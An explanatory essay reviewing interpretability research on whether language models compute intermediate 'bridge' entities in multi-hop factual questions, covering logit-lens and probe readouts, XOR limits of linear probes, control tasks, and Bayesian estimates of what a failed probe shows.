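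In the antonym result, "authentic" may rank highly because it competes with "auténtico", not because it is a step towards it. The logit lens shows what a hidden state would make the model say, and "authentic" is a plausible wrong answer to a prompt that starts with English words. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies similar tasks, such as finding an antonym and capitalising it ("fast", "Slow") or naming a river's country in French, and according to Khandelwal and Pavlick it consistently finds the compositional pattern. In those tasks, too, the intermediate value is almost the answer already. The same explanation does not fit a prompt where the intermediate value is "Scorsese" and the answer is "1942", because a person's name is not a plausible wrong answer when the prompt asks for a year.

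Across all the tasks, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Khandelwal and Pavlick interpret this as two distinct ways of processing, with few cases in between. The measure somewhat exaggerates the divide, because only ranks 3 to 10, in a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, give a score in the middle. A director ranked 11th and one ranked 50,000th both count as "very low", although 11th would be a strong trace by most standards.

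The results were similar in the other models they tested. In the table below, r² is the share of the variation between tasks that a linear fit explains. The last column concerns the geometric account discussed later.

| Model | Examples scoring below 0.1 or at least 0.5 | Readability and accuracy (r²) | Readability and translation fit (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 82% | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 3B Instruct | 81% | 0.14 | 0.68 |
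| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 85% | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 77% | 0.45 | 0.63 |

If models needed a readable intermediate value to answer correctly, they should do best on the tasks where that value is most readable. But accuracy and readability are only weakly correlated in four of the five models. With only 12 tasks, an r² of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that models can answer correctly with or without the intermediate step.

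When Khandelwal and Pavlick look at tasks separately, the intermediate value is often clearly readable in wrong answers as well as correct ones. Their pooled results appear to conflict with this, because across all tasks combined the value is much clearer in correct answers than in wrong ones. But they think this contrast more likely comes from differences between tasks. Tasks vary both in how readable their intermediate values are and in how many correct answers they contribute, so a few large tasks could produce the contrast by themselves.

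### A single vector from input to answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick propose that a model treats two tasks of the same form so differently because of how each task's inputs and answers are laid out in the model's vector spaces. A model starts by looking up an embedding, a fixed vector for each input token, and ends by comparing its last hidden state with an output vector for each possible next token (a row of the unembedding matrix U). For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding might produce a vector close to the correct output vector. Mathematicians call this shift a translation, a sense unrelated to translating between languages.

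Suppose the vectors had only two coordinates. Film A sits at (1, 0) and its director's birth year at (2, 3), while film B is at (2, 1) and its year at (3, 4). In both cases the step from film to year is

v = (1, 3)

If film C is at (4, 0), adding v gives (5, 3), and the method works for film C if the right year is at that point. The calculation doesn't pass through a point that represents the director.

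Adding the same vector to every word can't turn each one into the Spanish for its antonym. In a simple example, "hot" is at (1, 0) and "cold" is at (−1, 0), with their Spanish translations directly above them, "caliente" at (1, 3) and "frío" at (−1, 3). Getting from "hot" to "frío" requires adding (−2, 3), but getting from "cold" to "caliente" requires adding (2, 3). The best single compromise is the average, (0, 3), which wrongly takes "hot" to "caliente". No single vector works because antonymy runs both ways, and a vector that leads from "hot" to "cold" moves "cold" even further from "hot". A model therefore has to do something else, and it might find the English antonym first.

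To test the idea, Khandelwal and Pavlick averaged the embeddings of each input's tokens, took the output vector for the answer's first token, and fitted a single v for each task on 100 examples. They scored v on the remaining examples by the cosine similarity between the predicted and true vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Tasks that fitted a translation better had less readable intermediate values, with an r² of 0.65 for Llama 3 3B and an average of about 0.66 across the models.

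The direct route is therefore also linear, since a translation is the simplest case of a linear map with a constant added, Wx + b, in which W leaves x unchanged. On this account, a search for a linear trace of the director fails because the relation between film and year is simple enough not to need the director as an intermediate step. The failure does not imply that the model is doing something complicated and non-linear. Khandelwal and Pavlick also tried general linear maps in place of translations, and these predicted readability a little less well (r² of 0.53 on average).

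The correlation is impressive, but it may partly reflect how close together each task's answers lie. The best-fitting v is the average answer vector minus the average input vector, so it would be the same if someone shuffled the years among the films. A task whose answers are similar could therefore score well whichever answer belongs to which input. Birth years are a likely example, especially since Llama 3 splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so every year from 1940 to 1949 begins with the token "194". A vector that moves each film towards twentieth-century years in general would get a high cosine similarity without distinguishing Scorsese's birth year from anyone else's. Even in the antonym example above, the wrong prediction for "hot" has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the right answer.

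One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's own checks points in this direction. They fitted translations to each hop separately. The fit of the second hop predicted readability fairly well (r² of 0.51), but the fit of the first hop barely predicted it (0.02). Only the second hop has the same answers as the full task. Rescoring each translation on shuffled answers would show how much of the fit depends on getting the particular film right.

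The fact is also unlikely to be in the embeddings. The vectors for "Cape" and "Fear" are the same in a sentence about geography, and their average can hardly contain the birth date of the film's director. The layers in between must still recall something about the film, and the translation at best describes the net result of that recall.

### From "not readable" to "not computed"

Khandelwal and Pavlick ran two checks on whether the logit lens was missing intermediate values. One used a version of Patchscopes in which the second prompt is a list of random tokens, each repeated, followed by a placeholder. They inserted the hidden state at the placeholder, in the same layer it came from, and read off which token the model would repeat. The results were broadly similar to those of the logit lens, though in some tasks the intermediate value and the answer now emerged in the same layers.

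The link with geometry was much weaker under this readout, with an r² of 0.30 for Llama 3 3B instead of 0.65. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that intermediate values are better aligned with the directions the logit lens uses. The original figure might instead be inflated, because the logit lens and the translation fit both rely on the same output vectors.

The other check was an intervention. It uses pairs of tasks that share a first hop, such as antonyms into Spanish and antonyms into German:

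1. Run the German task on one word, say "philosophical", and save the hidden state where the intermediate value is most readable.
2. Run the Spanish task on another word, say "bogus", and insert the saved state at layer 18, about 70% of the way through the query's tokens. This is where readable intermediate values typically peak.
3. See whether the model now favours "práctico", the Spanish for "practical".

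Neither run would produce "práctico" on its own, so if its score rises, the inserted state probably carried the antonym "practical" and the Spanish run used it. In the antonym tasks, the score for this crossed answer rose by 0.20 on average. The score for the German run's own answer, "praktisch" in this example, rose by 0.24, and the score for the original right answer fell by 0.95. This is decent evidence that the readable antonym is more than a competing answer. But the patch lowered the original answer's score much more than it raised the crossed answer's. The saved state might also have contained the original word "philosophical", with the later layers computing its opposite.

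The effects were smaller in tasks that went from a product to its company and then to the company's chief executive or headquarters. Within those tasks, the effects were larger when the company was readable (a score of at least 0.5) than when it was not (at most 0.2), as we would expect if the readout tracked a real difference in processing. In the arithmetic tasks, the patch mostly carried over the other run's final answer.

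The intervention requires two tasks with the same first hop, so it can't be applied to the film task, the only one of the 18 that begins by finding a film's director. The evidence for the clearest case of direct processing therefore comes from readouts alone, and these could have missed a director in at least two ways.

The most obvious problem is that directors' names span several tokens, and the score measures only the first, which for Martin Scorsese is "Martin". A hidden state that strongly encoded "Scorsese" could therefore score near zero. The Patchscopes check has the same limitation because it also yields only one token. Antonyms are mostly short, common words, so the two tasks I have contrasted differ in how easy their intermediate values are to detect, in addition to any difference in how the model processes them.

 

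Other researchers treat such names differently. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) uses the logit lens for words that are a single token in the vocabulary and Patchscopes for longer ones. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recovering "France" from one hidden state is much easier than recovering "Mandelbrot" from the state at its last token, though it attributes most of the difference to how common a name is, not to its length. *Silent Dissent* (2026) checks the first token of every substantial word in a name, so either "Martin" or "Scorsese" would count. It accepts any rank in the top 100 and subtracts the rate at which an unrelated control entity ranks that high. A director ranked 40th would count as a hit under this rule but would score 0.025 under Khandelwal and Pavlick's measure.

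The model could also represent the director in a format that doesn't match the output vocabulary. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens assumes a match. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example from a model describing a kick without using the word "ball". At one hidden state in layer 42, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation, at about 0.001. This single state was picked to illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how often the logit lens fails this way, but it is a good reason to try the J-lens on the film prompts.

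Position matters less for the readouts, which cover every token of the query, than for the intervention, which inserts the state at one typical location. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes an experiment on questions that ask for the capital of the state or country where a given city is located. The state or country was readable both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city's name changed the answer more often. A weak effect at one location therefore does not rule out a strong one elsewhere.

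### What memorised associations would predict

If the model doesn't use the director, it presumably has some stored link between the film and the director's birth year. The answer could also be a guess based on the film's period, since the director of a film from the early 1990s may well have been born in the 1940s, but that would rarely give the exact year. Khandelwal and Pavlick used IMDb vote counts to select well-known films, which are the most likely to appear in training text alongside biographical details of their directors.

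A stored link should depend on how often the film and the year occur together. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for single hops, such as from a country to its capital. For each relation, they fitted one linear map from the first entity's hidden state to the final hidden state that yields the answer. They then tested whether they could change the model's answer to a chosen alternative by editing the first entity's state through this map. Success correlated strongly with how often the two entities appeared in the same training sequence (r = 0.82). The maps became almost perfectly reliable once the pairs in a relation co-occurred, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B.

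If a model has learned "film to director's birth year" as a single relation, the same should apply to that relation. This would connect the memorised association to the linear geometry that Khandelwal and Pavlick describe, but they didn't count co-occurrences, and most films probably don't appear with their director's birth year a thousand times. A model can also know a relation without having a good linear map for it. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. Each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average.

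Editing offers a more direct test. *MQuAKE* (2023) introduced the idea of changing one fact in a model and then asking a multi-hop question whose answer should change as a result. For example, we can edit a model so that the head of the British government is Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson, then ask who is married to the Prime Minister. The model should give a new answer if it works through the bridge entity, but keep the old one if it relies on a stored link between "British Prime Minister" and "Carrie Johnson".

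Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, applied this test to 3,000 chains of two to four hops from the *MQuAKE* data. They used GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and three editing methods. In more than two-thirds of the chains, the first entity and the final answer appeared together somewhere in Wikipedia. Twitter and the United States appeared together 35,435 times, so a model might be able to give the nationality of Twitter's chief executive without first identifying that person.

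Ju and colleagues asked each question in three phrasings. In 15–24% of chains, depending on the model and method, at least one phrasing produced the old answer even though the model gave every edited fact correctly when asked separately. From this, they attribute about 20% of all failures to shortcuts. These cases were more common, at 19–32%, among chains whose endpoints co-occurred more than ten times. Successful multi-hop edits were also more common in these chains, and Ju and colleagues infer that such facts are easier to edit. Easier editing could explain some of the increase, because a chain can count as a shortcut failure only if its single edits worked.

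An old answer isn't proof of a shortcut, however. The model may store a fact in several places, and an edit may change only the copy it uses for the single-hop question. The model could then still reach the old answer through the old bridge entity. To rule this out, researchers would have to check which bridge entity is active when the old answer appears. Most of the failures were other wrong answers, which at least one phrasing produced in 39–58% of chains.

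There is also good evidence that stored links don't explain every correct answer. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 7B could answer some two-hop questions whose first entity and answer had never appeared together in a training sequence. The film task would need a similar test, using films whose titles never appear with the director's year of birth in OLMo's public training data. If the model still gets the year right and the director remains unreadable, a hidden intermediate step becomes much more likely. If it no longer gets the year right, it was probably relying on a stored link.

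## The view that a failed linear probe does not show missing computation

Khandelwal and Pavlick's film results would be easier to interpret if we knew how often their readouts miss a director whom the model has identified. If misses are rare, an unreadable director is good evidence that the model took a direct route. If they are common, it is hardly evidence at all. The third view of multi-hop reasoning starts from this problem, and its argument has two premises and a conclusion:

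1. A linear probe can find a bridge entity only if the entity is linearly readable in the hidden states that the researcher examines, under the labels that the researcher has chosen, and with enough data to train the probe.
2. A model can work out a bridge entity and use it even when one of these conditions fails.
3. Therefore, a failed probe does not show that the model skipped the bridge entity.

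The conclusion follows, but only shows that a failed probe doesn't prove the computation is missing. To show that a failed probe is very weak evidence, the argument would also need the premise that probes often miss computation that is present. The argument's first premise is close to a definition of a linear probe. Its second premise is easy to show to be possible but much harder to show to be true of large language models, and most of the disagreement is about whether it is true of them.

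### The exclusive-or example

The standard proof that a linear probe can miss information uses two bits, a and b, each equal to 0 or 1. Their exclusive-or (XOR) is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates, h = (a, b). Each bit is linearly readable because it is one of the coordinates. A probe for the XOR needs weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c that make w₁a + w₂b + c positive when the bits differ and not otherwise:

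| a | b | XOR | What the probe needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c ≤ 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + c > 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + c > −c. Since c is at most zero, −c is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + c must be positive, which contradicts the last row. So no straight line gets all four cases right, and the best lines get three. For example, a + b − 0.5 fails only when both bits are 1.

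A trained probe can do even worse than the best line. If the four cases are equally common, the cross-entropy is lowest when every weight is zero, so the probe gives each case a probability of 50%. A researcher would see chance performance, even though the hidden state determines whether the bits match.

The next layer of a network can work out the XOR easily. It needs two units and the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

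XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses pairs of units like these in a small hand-built network that compares two pairs of objects. The network answers yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

However, the example is weaker evidence than it may seem. Once the network has computed the XOR, a linear probe on the two units' outputs would succeed, because their sum is the XOR. A researcher who checked every layer would miss it only if the network never passed it on in a linear format. That could happen in a transformer, since a layer can compute an intermediate value in its internal units and add only the result of the next step to the residual stream, where most probes are applied. Probe failure is also less likely in a real hidden state, which has thousands of coordinates. If one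 of them happened to carry the product ab, the XOR would be the weighted sum a + b − 2ab.

The Othello model from the first section shows the same pattern outside a toy example. A piece is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move, so its colour is the XOR of whether it is "mine" and whether white is to move. This would explain why the linear probes that Lee and colleagues describe did so much worse on colour than on ownership. The model stored the board linearly in terms of ownership, although earlier researchers had concluded that it stored the board non-linearly.

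### How a probe can miss a bridge entity

The Othello probes failed because of their labels, and probes for bridge entities may fail for the same reason. A researcher might train a probe to pick the director of *Cape Fear* from a list of 500 people. The model might represent only that the director is an American born in the early 1940s, which is nearly enough to answer a question about his year of birth. The probe would then fail even though the model had computed intermediate information about the director. A probe that must pick one name would also do badly if the model gives weight to several candidates at once, as Shalev and colleagues propose.

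The researcher may also be looking in the wrong place. In Biran and colleagues' tests, searching only the last token would have missed the bridge entity in many correctly answered questions. Searching everywhere avoids this but makes chance hits more likely.

A shortage of training data can seriously limit a linear probe. A probe for 500 directors on hidden states with 4,096 coordinates has about two million weights, but few directors have made enough well-known films to supply many training examples. With so little data, the probe can fit its training prompts perfectly and still fail on new ones.

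Sometimes the necessary information is spread over several tokens, and no single hidden state has all of it. Even if a linear probe reads several hidden states, a weighted sum can't check whether a feature of one matches a feature of another, because this is the XOR problem again. A probe that multiplies features can make this check. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested such a probe, which multiplied two weighted sums, on Pythia models of several sizes, using a task that depends on agreement between tokens. Its AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 16.8–20.0 percentage points higher than that of linear probes.

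Lee and Kondor also give a theoretical reason for regarding such probes as the natural next step. Two models can produce identical outputs while their final hidden states differ by an affine change of coordinates, meaning an invertible linear map plus a constant shift. What a family of probes can detect shouldn't depend on which of these coordinate systems a model happens to use. They prove that if the family also has a fixed, finite number of adjustable coefficients, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. (They assume that the family is closed under addition and scaling.) Linear probes are the family of degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of pairs of coordinates, which is enough for the XOR:

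XOR(a, b) = ½ − 2(a − ½)(b − ½)

A full degree-2 probe is more powerful than a linear one, but on 4,096 coordinates it needs about 8.4 million coefficients per label instead of 4,097. Probes with only one or a few products, like the one in the Pythia test, need far fewer than the full version. The argument from coordinates strictly applies only to the hidden state just before the output matrix, so it gives a reason to try these probes in the middle layers but doesn't prove that they are the right ones there.

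### Why a stronger probe does not settle the question

If linear probes miss too much, the obvious remedy is a more powerful probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, explain why its success would be hard to interpret. They measure how much a hidden state R reveals about a property T by the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

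where H(T) is the uncertainty about T beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Let S be the prompt. Since the model computes its hidden states from the prompt alone, they can't contain more information about T than the prompt does:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

By the data-processing inequality, a model's hidden states cannot contain more information about a property than the prompt does. If no two prompts ever produce exactly the same hidden states, the prompt can in principle be recovered from them, so they contain just as much information about the property as the prompt does. Pimentel and colleagues prove this for parts of speech and BERT, an early language model from Google, but the reasoning applies to any property and any model that meets the condition.

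For the spider prompt, this means that the hidden states always contain full information about the bridge entity, because the words "animal that spins webs" already determine the entity. This would be true even of a network with random weights. A failed probe can therefore show only that the information is hard to extract, not that it is absent. The earlier warning that a strong probe might make the first hop itself rests on the same reasoning.

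That warning applies less to arbitrary facts than to grammar. A probe can learn rules about nouns and verbs from examples, but no rule connects the title *Cape Fear* to Martin Scorsese. If a probe correctly predicts the directors of films it was not trained on, the information must have come from the model. Even then, the model might have recalled each film's period, genre and cast but not its director, and the probe might have inferred the director from those.

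Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the best probe they can find, however complex. They accept that researchers might prefer simple probes for finding out whether information is in a form that later processing can easily use, and they urge researchers to define this "ease of extraction" more precisely. Their experiments show that even powerful probes can miss information that must be there. They compared BERT's hidden states with fixed word vectors that ignore context, in 11 languages. By their theorem, BERT can't have less information about parts of speech than the word vectors do. But in six of the languages the estimate was lower for BERT, by as much as 4.2% of the total uncertainty in Turkish, even though they trained 50 multi-layer probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attribute this to a shortage of training data.

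*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* measures the opposite risk, that a probe succeeds by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify the grammatical category of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, another early language model. To test for memorisation, they added a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had one random category wherever it appeared.

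| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on memorisation, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units recovered much of the selectivity, so a non-linear probe can be fairly informative if it is small. The linear probe also memorised a great deal, so the control is worth running on linear probes too.

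Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language. They also point out that a lookup table with no learned weights would be an ideal solution to the control task. These are good reasons not to choose a probe by selectivity alone, but a researcher looking for bridge entities still has to rule out memorisation. The simplest way is to test the probe only on films left out of its training data. No probe could then beat chance on a control task that assigns each film a random director.

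A control can also target a specific confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. The researchers therefore shuffle the labels among states at the same position and train the probes again. Probes trained on the real labels score higher by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must detect more than position. For bridge entities, shuffling directors among films of the same decade would show whether a probe detects the director or only the decade.

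### Use without a readout

Control tasks help interpret successful probes. For failed probes, the important cases are those where a model uses information that a readout can't find. Huang and Chang (2025) report one from image recognition in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy.

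In their key experiment, Huang and Chang used one image with shapes A and B and another with only A, in the same place. They copied the hidden state at A from a middle layer of the two-shape run into the one-shape run. This changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. Shape A looks the same in both images, so its hidden state must have carried something about the rest of the picture, and the model must have used it. But linear probes on shape tokens recovered the count only weakly in the middle layers. They passed 90% accuracy only in the final layers, where patching the same tokens no longer affected the answer. Huang and Chang found this pattern in 20 pairs of images.

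The patching result is strong evidence that the hidden state mattered, but the probe's failure has at least two possible explanations other than a non-linear format. Each probe had about 750 training images for hidden states with 768 coordinates, few enough that it could fit the training data perfectly without learning anything general. The same amount of data was enough in the final layers, though, so the small training set can't fully explain the failure. The probes may also have been trained on the wrong labels. When Huang and Chang patched a rectangle's hidden state from a three-shape image into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. This suggests that the hidden state encodes something closer to the presence of other shapes than to an exact count. A probe trained to detect other shapes might have found it easily. The study therefore clearly shows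 a probe failing on a hidden state that the model used, but it doesn't show that no linear probe could read the information.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar case in language, using a lens instead of a trained probe. When a Claude model continues a passage with lines of roughly equal length, it breaks its own lines at about the right point, which requires some measure of the current line's length. But across 11 passages, almost no numbers appear in the J-lens, and replacing any counts in the forties with counts in the sixties does not move the line break.

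When the model is asked how long a line is, it answers "46" in one example, and numbers do appear in the J-lens, at 20 positions. They appear at even more positions when the model has to give the first letter of the count, although it never outputs a number. The lens can therefore detect line lengths in the same passage, so its failure during ordinary writing does not come from a general inability to detect numbers. The model seems to track length in one format for breaking lines and convert it into words only when a task requires it.

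This is good evidence against treating an empty J-lens as a sign of missing computation. It is weaker evidence against linear probes in general, because the J-lens covers only directions tied to words in the vocabulary. A probe trained on actual line lengths could find a linear direction that corresponds to no word. Line-breaking is also a routine skill, and the study presents it as unlike two-hop questions, in which the intermediate step usually does appear. It is an open question whether the film-to-year task is more like line-breaking or two-hop questions.

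The researchers are similarly cautious about the first third of the layers, where the J-lens shows mostly noise. Either those layers hold no readable concepts or the lens doesn't work on them. The researchers fed the model mixtures of two countries' input vectors and measured, without the J-lens, how close the resulting hidden state was to each country's own. In early layers, the hidden state followed the proportions of the mixture. From about the layer where the lens starts to work, it was close to one country's or the other's. Something seems to change at that depth, but the early layers might still contain concepts that the lens can't show. The tuned lens wouldn't necessarily do better, because it tends to skip ahead to the answer.

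### The case for taking linear readouts seriously

A defender of linear probes can reply that a linear format makes information easier for later layers to use, as well as easier for researchers to find. Each layer begins by rescaling the hidden state and multiplying it by weight matrices, so its inputs are weighted sums of coordinates. This includes the inputs to attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. If a bridge entity is linearly readable, a later layer can use it directly for the second hop. Otherwise, the later layer has to decode it first, so one might expect training to favour the linear format. The XOR example shows the limit of this reply, since one layer can decode two bits and use the result immediately.

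The evidence so far largely supports treating a failed linear probe as a sign of missing computation. Geiger and colleagues discuss neural networks that learned to compare pairs of objects. Researchers could not match groups of individual neurons to the steps of the task, but they could once they rotated the coordinates of the hidden state, which is a linear operation. In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that stores a variable non-linearly and uses it to produce its output. The literature is large, but as they also say, most of the relevant studies assume from the start that a linear map will find the variable, so they would not discover many exceptions.

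A year later, Lee and colleagues listed several representations that they classify as non-linear. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 arrange numbers in a spiral when adding. These examples are compatible with the 2025 statement because the two papers use "linear" differently. A circle is non-linear in that no single direction runs from Monday to Sunday, but a linear probe can still identify the day. If each row of the probe points towards one day on the circle, the weighted sum for that row is largest when the hidden state is at that day, so the probe identifies all seven correctly. Here too, whether the probe fails depends on the choice of label. A probe that predicted the day's number, from 1 to 7, with one weighted sum would do poorly, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale.

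The clearest format that defeats a linear probe comes from small recurrent networks, an older design, which researchers trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks use a vector's direction to record which symbol appeared and its length to record where. As a simplified example, suppose one coordinate goes up by 1 if the symbol is in first place and by 10 if it is in second. The symbol is then in first place when the value is 1 or 11, but not when it is 0 or 10. No single cut-off separates the two groups, and the best gets three of the four values right, as with the XOR. Nothing in Lee and colleagues' list clearly shows a pretrained language model depending on a format like this, though one entry, for the word "an" in GPT-2 Large, fits neither a line nor a circle and is harder to classify. On balance, the 2025 statement still seems to hold, but a list of published exceptions can't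 rule out others.

There is also a reason to keep the linear restriction even if exceptions turn up. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes four bits in two pairs. The obvious method is to check whether each pair matches, then answer yes if the two results agree. Their network checks the first pair but computes the final answer directly from all four bits, without checking the second pair separately.

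A non-linear probe would nonetheless indicate that the network had checked the second pair. The second pair has the same status as the first if the answer is yes and the opposite status if the answer is no, so the probe can compute its status perfectly from the two values that the network stores. A linear probe on those values can't, because this is another XOR. Here the failed linear probe gives the more accurate picture of what the network did. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser mappings permit too many claims about what a system represents. In the film task, a flexible enough probe might recover the director from the year of birth and the film's genre, even if the model had gone directly from film to year.

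### How much a failed probe should count

Both sides have a point, so what matters is how far a failed probe should change our minds. Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. Let C mean that the model computed the bridge entity, and N that the probe found nothing. Then

P(C | N) = P(N | C) · P(C) / [P(N | C) · P(C) + P(N | not C) · P(not C)]

Suppose that before the test we think it equally likely that the model computed the step and that it didn't. Suppose also that the probe finds nothing in 30% of cases where the model did compute it and in 95% of cases where it didn't, the other 5% being false alarms. These figures are invented for illustration. The result is

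P(C | N) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.625 = 0.24

The failed probe lowers the probability that the model computed the bridge entity from 50% to 24%. That is a substantial drop, but the probe may still have missed the computation.

The crucial number is the 30% miss rate, which researchers can estimate with positive controls. These are prompts where other evidence shows that the model uses a bridge entity, and the researcher applies the same probe to them and counts the misses. With the other figures unchanged, the answer depends heavily on the result:

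| Misses on positive controls | Probability that the model computed the step, after a failed probe |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 90% | 49% |

A probe that misses 5% of known cases makes a failure close to decisive. One that misses 90% leaves us almost where we started.

The controls should resemble the cases in question. A readout that reliably finds "spider" may still miss "Martin Scorsese", whose name takes several tokens. The evidence that the model represents the bridge entity in the controls should also come from a method other than the readout being tested. If researchers choose prompts where a J-lens swap changes the answer, they select for bridge entities that the J-lens captures, and so underestimate its miss rate. For the film task, an easy first check would be to put the director's name in the prompt, as in "Martin Scorsese directed *Cape Fear*. He was born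 in", and look for the name at "He". If the readout fails there, its failure on the original question is very weak evidence that the computation is missing. Success would be less informative, because the name is already in the text.

Several failed readouts are not necessarily much stronger evidence than one, because they may fail together. If two readouts each had the error rates above and their errors were independent, two failures would lower the probability to 9%. If they always failed together, the probability would stay at 24% after the second failure. The errors of the logit lens and the version of Patchscopes that Khandelwal and Pavlick used are probably partly correlated, since both methods identify a name by a single token.

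The starting probability also matters. If other evidence had already made us 90% confident that the model computed the step, the same failed probe would lower this only to 74%. We should be even more confident in the line-length test, because a model can hardly break lines in the right place without some measure of their length, so it is reasonable to attribute the failure to the lens. We can't be as confident in the film task, because a stored link between the film and the year would produce the same answer.

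## What can be read at one hop, at two and at more

A probe's miss rate is easiest to measure on single hops, because the model's output shows whether it worked out the answer. But that rate applies to longer chains only if intermediate answers stay as readable when hops are added, and they might not. Each hop uses some of the model's layers, and a bridge entity that the model needs only briefly could be hard to detect. The evidence comes partly from trained linear probes and partly from other readouts, including Patchscopes, which is not linear, so a result from one kind does not necessarily hold for the other.

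### One hop

When a model correctly answers a one-hop question, the answer is certain to be linearly readable only at the last token after the last layer, where the linear output matrix gives it the highest score. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a linear map can get the answer earlier, from the hidden state of the entity in the question. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model from 2021.

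Take the relation from a musician to an instrument. Let s be the hidden state at the end of "Miles Davis" in an early or middle layer, and let F(s) be the final hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". F covers everything the layers do in between, so it isn't linear. But near any one musician s₀ it is roughly

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

where J is a Jacobian, as in the J-lens. Hernandez and colleagues averaged J and the constant part over eight examples of a relation, scaled J up by a factor β, and obtained a single map for the whole relation:

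estimate(s) = β J s + b

They then checked how often this map and the model chose the same token for other entities. For about half of the 47 relations, the two agreed on more than 60% of entities. The map was nearly useless for some of the others. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, it agreed with the model at most 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name dozens of chief executives when asked.

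As with OLMo 7B's constellations, the linear map for chief executives fails on facts that the model can recall. One explanation is that nearly every company has its own chief executive, whereas many musicians share an instrument, so eight examples provide little information about the next one. The model may also not have retrieved the name yet at the company's own token. In longer chains, the bridge entity is often a singer, a director or a spouse, so a linear readout that does well on instruments or languages may miss many more of these.

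### Two hops, with a probe trained on one

The most direct test of whether single-hop probes carry over is from September 2026. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning matches what happens inside it. They used questions from Yang and colleagues' TwoHopFact and three models with 8–9 billion parameters. The procedure for two-hop questions was as follows:

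1. Train a linear probe on single-hop questions such as "The spouse of Hailey Bieber is". From the hidden state at the last token of "Hailey Bieber", the probe has to predict the first token of the answer, "Justin".
2. Ask the model the two-hop question, about the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber, and tell it to write down the bridge entity before it answers.
3. Apply the probe at the last token of "Hailey Bieber" in the question, and again where the name comes up in the first step of the written reasoning.
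4. If the probe points to Justin Bieber at either place, count the bridge entity as present internally.

The table gives the results as percentages of all test questions.

| Model | Reasoning and probe both give the right bridge | Only the probe does | Reasoning names a bridge that the probe doesn't find | Right bridge in neither | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 38.4 | 20.0 |
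| Qwen3 8B | 11.1 | 0.1 | 42.9 | 45.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.4 | 0.0 | 54.3 | 29.3 | 32.9 |

Hong and colleagues focus on the fourth column. In 32.0–54.3% of cases, the model writes a bridge entity that the probe does not detect. They suggest that the model doesn't recall this entity internally and reaches its answer by a shortcut.

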